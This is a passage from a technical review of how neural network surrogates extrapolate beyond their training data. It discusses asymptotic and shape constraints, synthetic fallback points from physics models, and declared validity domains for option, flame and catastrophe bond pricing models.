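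One of their examples is an option to buy a share at 10 in a year's time, with a volatility of 10% and an interest rate of zero. The option's value approaches zero at low share prices and the share price minus 10 at high ones. They set the limits at 7 and 13. At a share price of 13, the asymptote gives 3, and the Black–Scholes formula agrees to within 0.002. With 40% volatility, the formula would give 3.69, and a model that still switched to the same asymptote at 13 would be almost 19% too low. The designer therefore has to know both the asymptote's form and where it becomes accurate.

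Routray and Hientzsch report faster training and a better fit. However, their training inputs ran from 0 to 20, which included both outer regions, and they estimated the asymptotes from data there. The results show that the construction helps a network fit such functions, but not how it performs beyond the data.

Asymptotic formulas can also be of limited use. Amiriyan and Boutaib (2026), in *Asymptotically-informed neural networks for Black-Scholes implied volatility computation*, argue that these formulas are often unavailable, or become accurate only at strikes and maturities far beyond those in real markets. When they built such formulas into networks that convert option prices into volatilities, the networks consistently did worse than their other designs. Their preferred networks use weaker information, combining separate approximations for very low, middling and very high prices and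 learning from data where to switch between them.

*Differential Machine Learning* (2020) also describes a method that estimates the slope from data, assuming only that the price eventually becomes linear. ReLU networks eventually become linear automatically but tanh networks don't, so the paper advises against tanh units for prices. If the estimated slope is slightly wrong, the price error grows in proportion to the distance beyond the training range.

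### Shape constraints

A designer who doesn't know the asymptote may still know that the output never falls as an input rises. A network satisfies this condition everywhere, including outside the training range, if all its weights are non-negative and its units are increasing functions, because sums and compositions of increasing functions are increasing. However, many different functions satisfy the condition, so the output outside the training range can still vary widely.

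A model that fits exact values of $x^2$ between 0 and 3 and never decreases must predict at least 9 at $x = 6$. A random forest nearly meets this bound because its predictions stay flat beyond the training range. If the designer also knows that the curve is convex, meaning that its slope never falls, the prediction must be at least $9 + 6 \times 3 = 27$, since the slope at $x = 3$ is 6. The ReLU network that continues at this slope predicts exactly 27. The true value is 36, and neither constraint sets an upper limit.

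A false constraint can guarantee an error. The fitted line for the bacteria rises to about 25 colonies at 5.80 ml, the edge of its training range. A model that followed this line up to 5.80 ml, and whose predictions were constrained never to decrease, would have to predict at least 25 colonies at 11.60 ml, where the researchers counted about 15. More training data below 5.80 ml would not reveal the problem, because the constraint agrees with the trend there.

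### Synthetic points that fall back to a physics model

The hybrid air sensors switched to a linear formula at high concentrations. Another way to get a fallback is to train one network on real data inside the training domain and on synthetic points labelled by a physics model outside it. Pash, Hassanaly and Yellapantula (2024), in *a priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models*, propose this for simulations of turbulent flames, which need an approximate rule for mixing too fine for the simulation's grid. The better of their two procedures works as follows:

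1. Draw synthetic inputs evenly from a box 40% wider than the training range of each input.
2. Estimate the density of the real data with another network, and discard every synthetic point where the density exceeds the lowest value found at a real training point.
3. Label the remaining points with the physics model, adding noise if that model is uncertain.
4. Train on the real and synthetic points together.

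The paper's algorithm listing reverses the test in step 2, but the version in the text is correct. In a small demonstration, training on the synthetic points first and the real ones afterwards didn't work, because the network forgot the synthetic points' labels. With ten inputs, about 97% of the draws from the wider box fall outside the original one.

Pash and colleagues gave every synthetic point the same arbitrary label, a mean of 0 and the standard deviation of the real outputs. They left the physics labels for later work and did not test the fallback on flames. Their results show that a network can learn assigned behaviour outside its data. Adding more synthetic points brought its predictions there closer to the labels, but moved its predictions inside the data further from those of the original network. The shift inside the data accelerated once the synthetic points were about as numerous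 as the 7.9 million real ones.

The arbitrary label can also be used to detect out-of-range inputs. If the network returns values close to it, the input is probably outside the training domain. In tests on two flames, the flagged points agreed with the distance to the nearest training example. The network took about a thousandth of a second on one processor, while calculating the distances took 108 processor-hours. However, this detector used 10 million synthetic points, more than the number of real ones, and accuracy inside the domain falls faster when synthetic points outnumber real ones.

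The flags also showed that whether a flame was included in the training data is not a reliable guide to whether its points are new to the model. No points were flagged in a flame left out of the training data, but some were flagged in a flame that had contributed training data.

With physics labels, predictions outside the domain would look like ordinary predictions, so users would need a separate check to detect them. The physics model must also be valid outside the domain. In this case, its mean squared error on the test data was about 70 times the network's, so using it as a fallback would do more to prevent absurd answers than to preserve accuracy. The region covered by synthetic inputs also has limits, beyond which the network's form again determines its predictions.

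### Two surrogates that declare their domain

When the slow simulator is available, a designer can state where the surrogate applies and send everything else to the simulator. Sester and Xu (2025), in *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates*, do this for catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose their money if insured losses pass a threshold. They trained their networks on interest rates from 0% to 8%, 30 to 40 catastrophes a year, thresholds of $7 billion to $13 billion, maturities of 90 to 720 days and up to 12 coupon payments. For contracts outside these ranges, they recommend direct simulation or retraining on a wider range of inputs.

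They also measured errors near the edges, defined as the outermost 5% of a range at either end. Prices are fractions of the bond's face value, and the two columns use different distributions for the size of losses:

| Held-out contracts | Mean absolute error, gamma losses | Mean absolute error, lognormal losses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00274 | 0.00308 |
| Interest rate near an edge | 0.00304 | 0.00345 |
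| Catastrophe frequency near an edge | 0.00291 | 0.00328 |
| Loss threshold near an edge | 0.00305 | 0.00328 |
| Maturity near an edge | 0.00328 | 0.00366 |
| No coupons or 12 coupons | 0.00296 | 0.00333 |

The worst increase is about 20%, for maturity. All these contracts are still inside the training ranges, so the table doesn't show what happens just outside them. It also gives little information about the corners, because only about 12 of the 120,000 test contracts would be near an edge in all four continuous inputs at once.

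Sester and Xu queried the network outside its training ranges to check whether the price still moved in the right direction. They varied the interest rate up to 12%, the catastrophe frequency from 25 to 45 and the threshold from $5 billion to $15 billion, one at a time. It always did. This is reassuring but weak evidence of accuracy, because the price could still change by the wrong amount. Simulation is a practical fallback here, since it took between 0.04 and 0.58 seconds per price in their tests.

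van den Berg (2026), in *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks*, declares a domain that isn't a box. His surrogate prices options under GJR-GARCH, a model in which volatility reacts more strongly to falls in price than to rises. Three components add up to its persistence, which is the fraction of a volatility shock that remains after one step. The training data include only cases where the sum is below 0.95. Components of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 would each pass a separate check, but their sum of 1.00 is outside the domain.

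The average test error was within 10% of the noise in the simulated training data. Errors were largest near the persistence limit and at the shortest maturities, reaching about 1.7 times the noise level in the worst groups. The paper describes extrapolation beyond the sampled region as "not certified".

The persistence limit of 0.95 could matter quite often, because models fitted to daily share-index returns commonly have a persistence closer to 0.98. With daily steps, half of a volatility shock disappears in about 14 days at 0.95 and about 34 days at 0.98. A user whose model exceeds the limit would have to retrain the surrogate or return to simulation, which took about 48 seconds for 128 options at the accuracy of the training data.
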